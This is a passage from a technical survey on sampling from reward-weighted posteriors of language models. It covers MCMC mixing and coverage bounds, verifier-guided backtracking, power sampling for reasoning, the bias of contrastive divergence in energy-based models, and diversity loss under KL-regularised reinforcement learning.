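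Conductance gives bounds on the mixing time, but they can be very loose. In the example, the conductance $\Phi$ is nine in a million. A standard lower bound then implies that the chain needs at least 28,000 steps to come within 0.25 of the target in total variation from the worst start, and it actually needs 128,000. For an upper bound, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical theorem that the chi-squared divergence shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\Phi^2t/2}$. In the example, this guarantees a reduction by a factor of $e$ only every 25 billion steps.

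Bottlenecks also occur in real text. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied chains that repeatedly blank out one random token and let a model such as BERT fill the gap. They proved that the chance of leaving a region in one step is at most $|V|e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, and $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which tokens that keep the text in the region outscore those that would take it out. In runs of 10,000 steps, BERT's chains stayed near one configuration for hundreds to thousands of steps at a time. One trap consisted of 100-token texts that were almost entirely exclamation marks. At all 200 texts the researchers sampled on its boundary, the next step would on average add more exclamation marks.

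Sana and colleagues also showed that BERT's predictions for single gaps do not fit any consistent distribution over whole texts, so these chains do not target a posterior that anyone has specified. Still, the exponential dependence on temperature has a parallel in $p^*$, where $\beta$ acts as the temperature. When the base model proposes the moves, a chain targeting $p^*$ accepts a move that lowers the reward by 1 with probability only $e^{-1/\beta}$.

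### What the base model's coverage buys

Rejection sampling does not depend on mixing, because every draw it keeps is an exact, independent sample from $p^*$. On average it keeps one draw in $M$, where $M$ is the largest value of $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Rohatgi and colleagues call $M$ the sequence-level coverage coefficient. It is 1.61 in the three-output example and grows as acceptable outputs become rarer in the base model.

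The same number gives Metropolis–Hastings with base-model proposals a guarantee at finite time. Write $w(x)=p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. The chance of moving from $x$ to a different output $x'$ is

$$p_0(x')\min\left\{1,\frac{w(x')}{w(x)}\right\}=\min\left\{p_0(x'),\frac{p^*(x')}{w(x)}\right\}\ \ge\ \frac{p^*(x')}{M},$$

because $w$ never exceeds $M$, and the chance of staying at $x$ is at least $p^*(x)/M$ for the same reason. Each step therefore has at least one chance in $M$ of acting as a fresh, exact draw from the target. After $n$ steps the total variation distance is at most $(1-1/M)^n$, which is below 0.0001 after ten steps in the three-output example. No bottleneck can hold this chain for much longer than $M$ steps. But it is no cheaper than rejection sampling, and without a bound on $M$ nobody knows when to stop it.

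No other algorithm can do much better with the same information. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that an algorithm that can only draw from the base model and score complete outputs must, in the worst case, score a number of outputs proportional to $M$. In their construction with $M$ set to a million, a randomly chosen set containing one in every 100,000 outputs earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is about 0.07. The exact posterior gives this set about 91% of its mass. An algorithm that scores 25,000 outputs has at least a 75% chance of finding none of the set, in which case it behaves as if no output earned a reward. The construction has no pattern to exploit, so an algorithm can beat the bound only on problems with some structure it can use.

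### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

Scores for unfinished answers provide such structure. The value of a prefix is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's completions of it. Multiplying the base probability of each possible next token by the value of the prefix it would create, then normalizing, gives exactly the next-token probabilities of $p^*$. A sampler with exact values could therefore sample from $p^*$ in one pass. In practice, developers train a second model, called a process verifier, to estimate the values from sample completions.

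Small errors in these estimates can compound. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes a string of letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the target is the uniform distribution over strings without a c. Suppose the verifier overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%. The one-pass sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, the chance that at most half of them are a falls from 51% to 7%. A string of all a's and a string of all b's should be equally likely, but the all-a string becomes about $10^{41}$ times as likely, so the guarantee that equally rewarded outputs keep their odds no longer holds.

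Rohatgi and colleagues correct these errors with VGB, an algorithm that can delete tokens as well as add them. It generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989. At each step, VGB stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it adds a token or deletes the last one, choosing among the possible moves in proportion to their weights. The weight for adding a token is the token's base probability times the estimated value of the longer prefix, and the weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current prefix.

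Detailed balance explains why this works. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix $s$ and $s$ without its last token equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to $p_0(s)$ times the estimated value of $s$. A complete answer $x$ has only one link. If the algorithm uses the true reward there, the rate is proportional to $p_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, so the walk's visits to complete answers follow $p^*$, and errors of any size in the other estimates affect only the speed.

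If every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$ steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the distribution of complete $H$-token answers within $\delta$ of $p^*$ in total variation. The walk may end on an unfinished answer, so the algorithm may have to repeat it a number of times proportional to $H$, though an older refinement removes this extra factor of $H$.

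A bound $\delta$ on total variation usefully limits the probability of a rare disaster only when $\delta$ is tiny. Because the number of steps grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, tightening $\delta$ from 0.1 to one in a million takes only about six times as many steps. The probability of an event that has a one in a million chance under the target can then at most double. Few approximation results are strong enough to preserve that guarantee.

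The result also requires less coverage from the base model. When the vocabulary is too large to check every continuation, the computation needed for each step depends on the largest factor by which $p^*$ raises the probability of a single next token. In the letter example, that factor is 1.5, while the factor for the whole string is $1.5^{1000}$, or about $10^{176}$, which makes rejection sampling infeasible.

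A quadratic number of queries is close to the best possible. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) proved in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that with estimates accurate only to a constant factor, no algorithm can always come within 0.1 of the target in total variation using substantially fewer than $n^2$ queries for outputs of length $n$. This settled a question Hayes and Sinclair asked in 2010. Exact values require only about $n$ queries, so for an output of length 1,000, imprecise values can raise the number of queries from about a thousand to near a million. Golowich and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can beat the quadratic bound if it is given in advance a small enough class of distributions that contains the target.

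Other targets are even harder to sample from. Diffusion models generate data, such as images, by gradually removing noise. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) shows that sampling from a diffusion model reweighted by a quadratic reward can be computationally intractable, even when the reward penalizes movement along just one direction.

VGB's strongest guarantee also requires a bound on the verifier's error at every prefix, which training on sample completions does not provide. Rohatgi and colleagues have a second theorem for errors that are small only on average over prefixes drawn from $p^*$. It requires on the order of $H^5/\delta^4$ steps and guarantees only coverage, meaning that outside a share $\delta$ of the target's probability mass, no output is more than $48H(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$ times less likely than it should be. With 1,000 tokens and $\delta=0.01$,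 that factor is at least 4.8 million, so the theorem can hold even if an output practically never appears. It also doesn't limit how far a rare output's probability can rise above its target value. The researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation if the errors are small only on average over the base model's own prefixes.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB by having a language model with half a billion parameters write test cases for a Python function, collecting 1,000 valid ones in each of 20 runs. Compared with one-pass sampling, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70, but the mix of data types and the number of distinct test cases hardly changed. The finite-time guarantee does not cover these runs, because they stopped at the first complete answer and the theorem assumes a fixed number of steps. A faster variant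 with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of queries almost tenfold on another task but lost VGB's closer match to the target.

### Resampling the end of an answer

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses Metropolis–Hastings without a verifier or external reward. Its target is proportional to $p_0(x)^\alpha$ with $\alpha=4$, a sharpened version of the base model. Since $p_0^\alpha=p_0\exp((\alpha-1)\log p_0)$, this is a target posterior in which the reward is the base model's own log-probability and $\beta=1/3$. Even exact sampling from this target would discard uncertainty. If two answers each consist of a single text and their probabilities are in the ratio 70 to 30, sharpening changes the ratio to about 97 to 3.

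Lowering the temperature of each next-token choice does not give the sharpened distribution. To adapt Karan and Du's example, suppose that one first token leads to a single answer with probability 0.40 and another leads to three answers with probability 0.20 each. With $\alpha=2$, the sharpened distribution favours the first token, because $0.40^2=0.16$ exceeds $3\times0.20^2=0.12$. Low-temperature sampling favours the second, because it squares that token's total probability, and $0.60^2=0.36$ exceeds $0.16$.

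The sampler builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it makes ten attempts to improve the text so far. Each attempt picks a position uniformly at random, rewrites everything after it at low temperature, and applies the acceptance rule. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with the chain. The same model trained with GRPO reached 78.5%. On programming problems, the chain scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7%. The chain's answers were also more varied than GRPO's, since the chance that at least one was correct kept rising as more answers were sampled. The chain required generating almost nine times as many tokens.

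None of this shows that the samples follow the sharpened distribution. The chain can reach every text, so it converges in the limit, but Karan and Du acknowledge that the mixing time could be exponential. They report that accuracy stays roughly stable beyond ten attempts per block. This is weak evidence of convergence, because a chain can look stable before it converges. In the two-mode example, the smaller mode's share rises by only 0.1 percentage points between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

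A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), identifies a likely bottleneck. An early choice, such as whether to prove a theorem by induction or by contradiction, determines much of what follows, but uniformly chosen positions are rarely early enough to revisit it. If the choice comes within the first 30 tokens of a 3,072-token answer, the ten final attempts together have about a 10% chance of reaching it. Earlier attempts revisit it more often, but the sampler then accepts or rejects the change based on an unfinished answer.

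Zhou and colleagues instead pick positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same diagnosis in *Sample Where You Struggle* and also direct their sampler to uncertain positions. Zhou and colleagues proved that, in a simplified tree of possible arguments, their chain needs a number of steps proportional to the number of decisions. A chain that picks positions uniformly needs at least on the order of the answer's length divided by the position of the first decision. The proof assumes that all the arguments are about equally likely and that uncertainty jumps only at real decisions. Real text fits the second assumption only loosely. Rewriting from positions with large jumps gave a distinct final answer 63% of the time, and rewriting from positions with the smallest jumps still gave one 47% of the time.

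Their experiments also give evidence about convergence, because the old and new samplers have the same target and make the same number of attempts. If both had converged, their accuracy would match apart from random variation. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 73.1% with uniform positions and 79.0% with the new ones, so at least one sampler had not converged. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 79.5% and 80.2%, which is consistent with convergence but does not establish it, since both chains could be missing the same region.

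Better sampling may not always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reran Karan and Du's sampler with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The sampler scored 13.75% on the 2025 problems, against 13.33% for always choosing the most probable next token, and 10.00% against 11.11% on the 2022–2024 problems. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% under standard sampling to 22.4% under Karan and Du's sampler, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Language models often give repetitive text a high probability, so an exact sample from the sharpened distribution might also be repetitive. The scores alone don't show whether the weak results come from this fault in the target or from slow mixing.

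Running many partial answers in parallel and reweighting them is another way to speed up sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speeds 7 to 40 times those of Metropolis–Hastings, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Developers who use chains inside training have less computation available for each chain, since they need new samples for every update. They usually stop each chain early, which can bias the gradient, as Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*.

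## Contrastive divergence and the bias of short chains

Sampling from a finished model with too short a chain affects only that answer, but training with such chains introduces an error into the model's parameters that persists. Researchers have trained energy-based models with short chains since 2002, and there are now theorems about when this works and experiments on what happens when it fails.

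### A data term and a model term

An energy-based model gives every output $x$ a number $U_\theta(x)$, its energy, and defines

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{\exp(-U_\theta(x))}{Z_\theta},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Low energy means high probability. Almost any function can serve as the energy, including a neural network with a single number as its output. The target posterior $p^*$ also has this form, with energy $-\log p_0(x)-r(x)/\beta$. In that case the developer knows the energy and only has to sample, whereas here training has to find the energy from data. Ordinary language models avoid the problem because they normalize their probabilities one token at a time.

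Maximum likelihood training looks for the parameters that make the training data most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from the data distribution to the model. Song and Kingma derive the gradient step by step. For a single output,

$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x)=-\nabla U_\theta(x)-\nabla\log Z_\theta.$$

Since $Z_\theta$ is a sum of exponentials, its part of the gradient is an average over the model:

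$$\nabla\log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum_x\exp(-U_\theta(x))\,(-\nabla U_\theta(x))=-\sum_x p_\theta(x)\nabla U_\theta(x).$$

Averaging over the data then gives

$$\nabla L=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla U_\theta]}_{\text{data term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla U_\theta]}_{\text{model term}}.$$

The data term lowers the energy of the training examples, and the model term raises the energy of outputs that are currently likely under the model. The data term is easy to compute from a batch of examples. The model term is an average over all possible outputs, so in practice it requires samples from $p_\theta$. One exact sample would give an unbiased estimate, but drawing one may take a very long chain.

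### Starting the chain at the data

Geoffrey Hinton's contrastive divergence (2002) replaces the long chain with a few steps from a good starting point. The procedure, known as CD-$k$, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. From each example, run $k$ steps of a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is $p_\theta$. Often $k$ is 1.
3. Average $\nabla U_\theta$ over the end points of the chains, subtract its average over the training examples, and move $\theta$ a small distance in that direction.
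4. Discard the end points and begin again with the new $\theta$.

If the model already matched the data, the chains would start in equilibrium and even one step would give exact samples. If it doesn't match, the chains drift towards outputs to which the model gives too much probability, and the update raises the energy there. But short chains stay near the data, so the model can have low energy in distant regions that the chains never reach. Gagnon and Lajoie (2022), in *Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs*, call these regions spurious minima.

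Tieleman introduced persistent contrastive divergence in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*. It continues the same chains from their end points after each update. If $\theta$ changes slowly, many short runs add up to roughly one long one. Tieleman found that it modelled and classified data better than ordinary contrastive divergence and was equally fast. Later systems keep a pool of thousands of old end points and occasionally replace one with random noise. Gagnon and Lajoie argue that this is no longer contrastive divergence, because the chains are meant to sample from the model, not to test whether it drifts away from the data. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling* that persistent chains can still get stuck. Their method starts each chain from a training image shrunk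 to a single pixel and adds detail in stages, which makes the result less dependent on the original image.

### A wrong answer where learning stops

Suppose half the training data are A and half are B, but the model assigns 25% probability to each and 50% to a third output, C. Each output has its own adjustable energy. The chain moves freely between A and B but never reaches C in the steps it runs.

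| Output | Data | Model | End points of short chains | Exact change in energy | Contrastive divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0% | 50% | 0% | +0.50 | 0 |

The last two columns give the change per unit of learning rate. Exact training would lower the energies of A and B and raise that of C. Contrastive divergence leaves the energies unchanged, because the end points of its chains have the same distribution as the data. Learning has stopped, although the forward KL from the data to the model is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the model assigns half its probability to C, which never occurs in the data.

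The update would be zero however much probability C had, even at 99%, where the forward KL would be 4.6 nats. The energy of C therefore depends on the initial parameters or, in a neural network, on side effects of fitting A and B. If a developer then used this model as a base model and conditioned it perfectly on a reward that is equal for all three outputs, C would keep its 50%.

The example still works if chains can cross the barrier but rarely do. If a chain at A or B has a one in a million chance of moving to C at each step, about 0.00001 of the chains will be at C after ten steps. The update to C's energy then has the right sign but is 50,000 times too small. With 1,000 chains per batch, about one batch in a hundred would include a chain that visits C. Persistent chains that started at the data would do little better at first. Chains that started from random noise might land in C, and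 training would then raise C's energy until they left.

### The early analyses of the bias

Hinton motivated the method with a difference of two divergences. If $s_k$ is the distribution of the chains after $k$ steps, the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(s_k\|p_\theta).$$

The objective is never negative, because running the chain cannot increase the divergence from $p_\theta$. Du, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model* that it is zero only when the model equals the data distribution, and Gagnon and Lajoie make the same claim. The claim holds only if the chain can reach every output. In the three-output example, both divergences are $\log 2$, so the objective is zero even though the model differs from the data distribution.

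The usual update also isn't the gradient of this objective. The full gradient has a third term, which accounts for how changing $\theta$ changes where the chains end up. Most implementations omit it because Hinton judged it negligible. A similar error occurs when reinforcement learning code places the KL penalty in the loss. Du and colleagues estimated the missing term for image models and found that it was a significant part of the gradient. They report that training without it often produces energies that make sampling difficult. Including it let them train for longer and drop several techniques that earlier researchers had needed for stability.

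Restricted Boltzmann machines are energy-based models with one layer of visible binary units and one of hidden units. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved the stronger result that the CD-1 update for these models is not the gradient of any function, so training does not steadily improve any single quantity. They also constructed a contrived penalty on the parameters that makes learning cycle forever, but showed that a fixed point exists for a large class of penalties.

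In *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton studied how far fixed points lie from the maximum likelihood solution, using models small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their simplest model has two binary units and one weight $w$. The state 11 has probability $e^w/(3+e^w)$, and the other three states are equally likely. They proved that CD-1 and maximum likelihood agree only on a vanishingly small set of data distributions.

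Suppose, for example, that the two units always match, so half the data are 00 and half are 11. Maximum likelihood sets $e^w=3$, which gives 11 its correct probability of 50%. When one unit is on, the other is on with probability $\sigma=e^w/(1+e^w)$. Resampling the first unit and then the second therefore leaves both on with probability $\sigma(\tfrac12\sigma+\tfrac14)$. CD-1 stops when this equals one half, which happens at $\sigma\approx0.781$ and $e^w\approx3.56$, so the model gives 11 a probability of 54%. The forward KL rises only from 0.549 to 0.553 nats. Nearly all the error is a family gap, since the model gives 00, 01 and 10 equal probability for every value of $w$.

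Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton found that the bias is usually small for this model. Over 10,000 randomly chosen data distributions, the divergence between the two solutions was almost always less than 5% of the error that maximum likelihood itself left. They recommended training mostly with contrastive divergence and finishing with a short run of maximum likelihood. But the largest biases arose for data distributions that give some states almost no probability. The researchers noted that real data are often like this, because large parts of the space of possible data have negligible probability.

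Fischer and Igel derived an upper bound on the gradient bias for restricted Boltzmann machines. The bound depends on the number of chain steps, the number of variables, and the largest change in energy that flipping one variable can cause. It also depends on the total variation distance between the model and the chain's starting distribution. Training usually enlarges the weights, which permits larger energy changes, so a chain that was long enough early in training may be too short later.

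### When the estimates converge to the truth

Yuille (2004), in *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences*, gave early conditions under which contrastive divergence reaches the optimal solution. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence Algorithm in Exponential Family*, object that even a simple two-dimensional Gaussian model does not satisfy them. Their theorem covers exponential families, in which the energy is linear in the parameters. Up to a term that does not depend on $\theta$, the energy is $U_\theta(x)=-\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features. The theorem assumes that the data come from a member of the family, with true parameters $\theta_\star$.

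The proof explains why a few steps can be enough. Let $d$ be the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta_\star$. The exact gradient pulls $\theta$ towards the truth with a strength of at least $\mu d$, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the likelihood curves. Each chain step multiplies the square root of the chi-squared divergence from $p_\theta$ by at most a factor $\alpha<1$. The chains start at the data, so this divergence is itself at most proportional to $d$, and the bias after $k$ steps is at most $B\alpha^k d$ for some constant $B$, apart from sampling error. Bias and pull therefore shrink together as $\theta$ approaches the truth, and the pull wins if

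$$B\alpha^k<\mu.$$

If $B/\mu$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, seven steps satisfy this condition. For the two-mode chain that took 100,000 steps to relax, $\alpha$ is 0.99999 and the condition requires about 460,000 steps. When the chain can never reach some output, as in the three-output example, $\alpha$ is 1 and no number of steps satisfies it.

Jiang and colleagues also require a small learning rate, parameters confined to a bounded region, features without heavy tails, and chains whose behaviour varies smoothly with $\theta$ and has limited variance. The factor $\alpha$ must hold throughout that region. Under these conditions, the average of the parameters over training converges to the true parameters, with an error of roughly $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ training examples.

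*Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (Glaser, Huang and Gretton, 2025) improved the rate to $n^{-1/2}$, the best possible in general, for training that uses each example once. Halving the error then takes four times as much data instead of eight times. The result requires the chains to mix quickly only for averages of the features and of their products. If $k$ also grows with the logarithm of $n$, averaging the parameters over training gives an estimate whose variance is at most four times the theoretical minimum in the limit of large $n$. When training reuses the data, the rate is slower by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ under assumptions close to those of Jiang and colleagues. More chain steps reduce the bias but do not remove the extra variance from estimating the model term with random samples.

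If the learned parameters converge to the true ones, even the probabilities of rare events can be accurate. If the length of $\phi(x)$ never exceeds $M$, the ratio between the learned and true probabilities of any output lies between $e^{-2Md}$ and $e^{2Md}$. At $Md=0.05$, no probability is wrong by more than about 11%, however small it is. A small KL divergence does not guarantee such a bound on the ratio.

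The assumptions, however, exclude the cases that matter most for modern systems, because neural network energies are not linear in their parameters and real data rarely come from a member of the model's family. Glaser and colleagues warn that several separated modes can push $\alpha$ close to 1, that very heavy tails can rule out any $\alpha$ below 1, and that the constant linking parameter error to chi-squared divergence may be large. They say their results apply to a "long-run" regime, in which the chains are long enough for the likelihood's curvature to outweigh the bias.

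### Correct samples from an incorrect density

For images, researchers usually use Langevin dynamics, a chain that moves downhill in energy and adds random noise $z$ at every step:

$$x'=x-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_xU_\theta(x)+\epsilon z.$$

Some training methods start every chain from the same noise distribution and run it for a fixed number of steps $k$. Let $q_\theta$ be the distribution of the end points. Training stops when $\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[\nabla U_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla U_\theta]$. This condition constrains the end points and doesn't involve $p_\theta$, the density that the energy $U_\theta$ defines.

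A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two can be. Let the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the energy be $ax^2/2$, so the model is a normal distribution with variance $1/a$. If the chains start with mean 0 and variance $v_0$, then after $k$ small steps their variance is

$$v_k\approx\frac1a+\left(v_0-\frac1a\right)e^{-ak\epsilon^2}.$$

Training adjusts $a$ until $v_k=1$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the solutions are as follows.

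| Where the chains start | Steps | Variance of the learned density | Its probability of a value beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide noise, variance 100 | 200 | 0.39 | about 2 in a million |
| Wide noise, variance 100 | 400 | 0.69 | about 300 in a million |
| Wide noise, variance 100 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 2,700 in a million |
| A single point at 0 | 200 | 1.25 | about 7,300 in a million |
| The data | 200 | 1.00 | 2,700 in a million |

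In every row the end points follow the data distribution, so no test of these samples could distinguish the rows. Yet the learned densities differ at extreme values by a factor of several thousand. Running the first row's sampler for 400 steps instead of 200 reduces the variance of the samples from 1 to about 0.4. The extra steps bring the samples closer to the density that the energy defines, but further from the data. The last row is correct because the model can represent the data exactly, as the convergence theorems require.

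### Experiments with image models

Two papers from the same group at UCLA document this in neural networks. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues trained networks with chains of 5 to 100 Langevin steps, starting from uniform noise. With 100 steps, their samples of faces and bedrooms scored better than those of the image generator DCGAN on a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images. But the researchers called the procedure "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", and they used the 100-step sampler, rather than the learned energy, as their model of the data.

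They also varied the number of steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The image score, for which lower is better, improved from 213 with 5 steps to 92 with 25 and 64 with 100. The runs with fewer steps also added more noise to the training images, which may explain some of the difference. As the number of steps grew, the average slope of the energy along the chain fell from 7.78 to 1.76 and then 0.49, so the slope multiplied by the number of steps stayed between about 39 and 49. Training made the energy just steep enough to carry noise to realistic images in the steps available, much as $a$ adjusts to the length of the run in the one-dimensional example.

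A converged chain's output would not depend on its starting point, but these samplers do not mix, and the final image depends strongly on the initial noise. The researchers use this dependence to turn one face smoothly into another by gradually changing the noise.

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019), Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues trained a network on photographs of flowers, using 100-step chains started from noise. To test the learned energy, they then ran much longer chains from real photographs. The flowers turned into oversaturated images with far lower energy than any real photograph, so the model gave most of its probability to pictures unlike its training data. They report the same defect in all the earlier neural network energies they examined. In two-dimensional tests, where they knew the true density, samples from short chains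 matched it, but the learned density was much too concentrated.

The difference between the average energies of real and generated images settled near zero after a few updates whether or not the chains converged, so the problem did not show in the training curves. To learn an energy with realistic long-run samples, the researchers had to match the noise in each Langevin step to the scale of variation in the data and run the chains for much longer. Chains that started from noise took about 20,000 steps per update, but 500 were enough with a pool of 10,000 persistent images.

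Even this success leaves the total probability of each region uncertain. The researchers treat long chains that start at the data or come from the persistent pool as approximate samples from the model, but they acknowledge that these chains may not cross between modes. In the three-output example, a chain that started at the data could alternate between A and B for a million steps and produce only realistic outputs, even if the model gave C half its probability.

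## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the loss of variety

A language model can draw exact samples from itself, so reinforcement learning avoids the short-chain bias of contrastive divergence. But training can still end far from the target posterior. One guarantee that may then fail is that outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the base model.

Researchers often measure variety with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that training with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for larger $k$.

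On the problems used in training, exact conditioning could not cause this fall. If the base model solves a problem with probability $A$, its pass@k is $1-(1-A)^k$. The exact posterior multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never below 1, so pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. For example, a base model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a pass@256 of 92%, and at $\beta=0.1$ the exact posterior would solve it on 99.6% of single tries. If pass@256 falls on such a problem, either the trained model has not reached the exact posterior or its training did not target one.

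### Positive probability is not variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, infer from the exact optimum that a model will keep its variety. They train a generator to turn correct steps of a mathematical solution into wrong ones, and a detector to catch the errors. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the detector misses, 0 for one it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The objective includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with weight 0.01. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

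According to an appendix, the formula for the target posterior follows from the KL penalty, and every factor in it is positive. A corollary states that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

But a positive probability can be negligible. With both the penalty and the bonus, the optimum is proportional to $\sqrt{p_0(x)}\,e^{50V(x)}$, where $V(x)$ is the average reward for step $x$. Suppose two wrong steps are equally likely under the base model. If one fools the detector 60% of the time and the other 50%, the first is 148 times as likely as the second at the optimum. If one always fools the detector and the other never does, the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$. The paper notes that the optimum concentrates on the best outputs as the penalty weight shrinks.

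The corollary would also hold for a network that had visibly collapsed, because token probabilities are almost never exactly zero. Moreover, the trained generator may differ from the optimum. In a footnote to a different theorem, Juneja and colleagues warn that an equilibrium among distributions might not correspond to any setting of the weights, and that gradient training might not find it.

### The target for right-or-wrong rewards

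Dymetman gives a more careful account of how a loss of variety can arise. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Without a KL penalty, all models that are always correct tie for the maximum score. The penalty breaks the tie by favoring the one closest to the base model, which is the base model conditioned on correctness. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. Its KL divergence from the base model is $-\log A$, where $A$ is the probability that the base model answers correctly.

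At any $\beta>0$, the target posterior is correct with probability

$$\mu=\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The target keeps the base model's relative odds among correct answers, so it differs from the filtered model only in the mass $1-\mu$ that it leaves on wrong answers. The total variation distance between them is $1-\mu$, and the forward KL from the filtered model to the target is $-\log\mu$. Both go to zero as $\beta$ shrinks. For $A=0.35$ and $\beta=0.1$, both are below 0.0001.

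The reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite at every $\beta$, because the target posterior $p^*$ always leaves some mass on wrong answers. Any language model with positive token probabilities also leaves mass there, so a developer who tried to minimize this divergence directly would get infinity for every candidate model. Minimizing reverse KL can approach the filtered model only indirectly, by using $p^*$ at small $\beta$ as the target.

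The formula for $\mu$ also shows that the effect of $\beta$ depends on how often the base model is correct. For a target that is correct 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the base model is correct 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate $\beta$ from it.

Small values of $\beta$ become a problem when the trained model can't represent the target. Take two models $q_1$ and $q_2$ that are correct with probability $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The identity that links the objective to the posterior gives

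$$\mathrm{KL}(q_1\|p^*)-\mathrm{KL}(q_2\|p^*)=\mathrm{KL}(q_1\|p_0)-\mathrm{KL}(q_2\|p_0)-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\beta}.$$

One extra percentage point of accuracy therefore offsets $0.01/\beta$ nats of distance from the base model, which is 0.1 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 10 nats at $\beta=0.001$. As $\beta$ falls, accuracy comes to outweigh everything else in ranking the available models.

The most accurate models available may have little variety. A model can memorize one answer by giving one token high probability at each position, but to match the filtered model it must compute, at every branch, how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. Process verifiers estimate these probabilities, called prefix values, with error. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that for some base models and simple checkers, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered model.

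### Twenty-seven sequences

Dymetman demonstrates the mechanism on an example small enough to compute without sampling. An output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and it is correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model is restricted to bigram models, in which the last token can depend on the middle token but not on the first. No bigram model can equal the filtered model, because the filtered model's last token must match its first.

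| β | Entropy of the trained model (nats) | Where its probability lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% on 000 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

The base model's entropy is about 3.1 nats and the filtered model's is about 2.0. At $\beta=0.2$, three sequences have 97% of the trained model's probability. The other six correct sequences have almost none, though they have about 49% of the filtered model's probability. At $\beta=0.1$, a single sequence has 97% of the trained model's probability.

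Other bigram models fit the filtered model much more closely than the trained model does. At small $\beta$, the forward KL from the filtered model to the trained model is about 6.3 nats, compared with 1.02 for the best bigram model by that measure. The total variation distance between the filtered and trained models is 0.67, and a search found a bigram model at 0.37. But the bigram model with the best forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model, so few developers would accept it.

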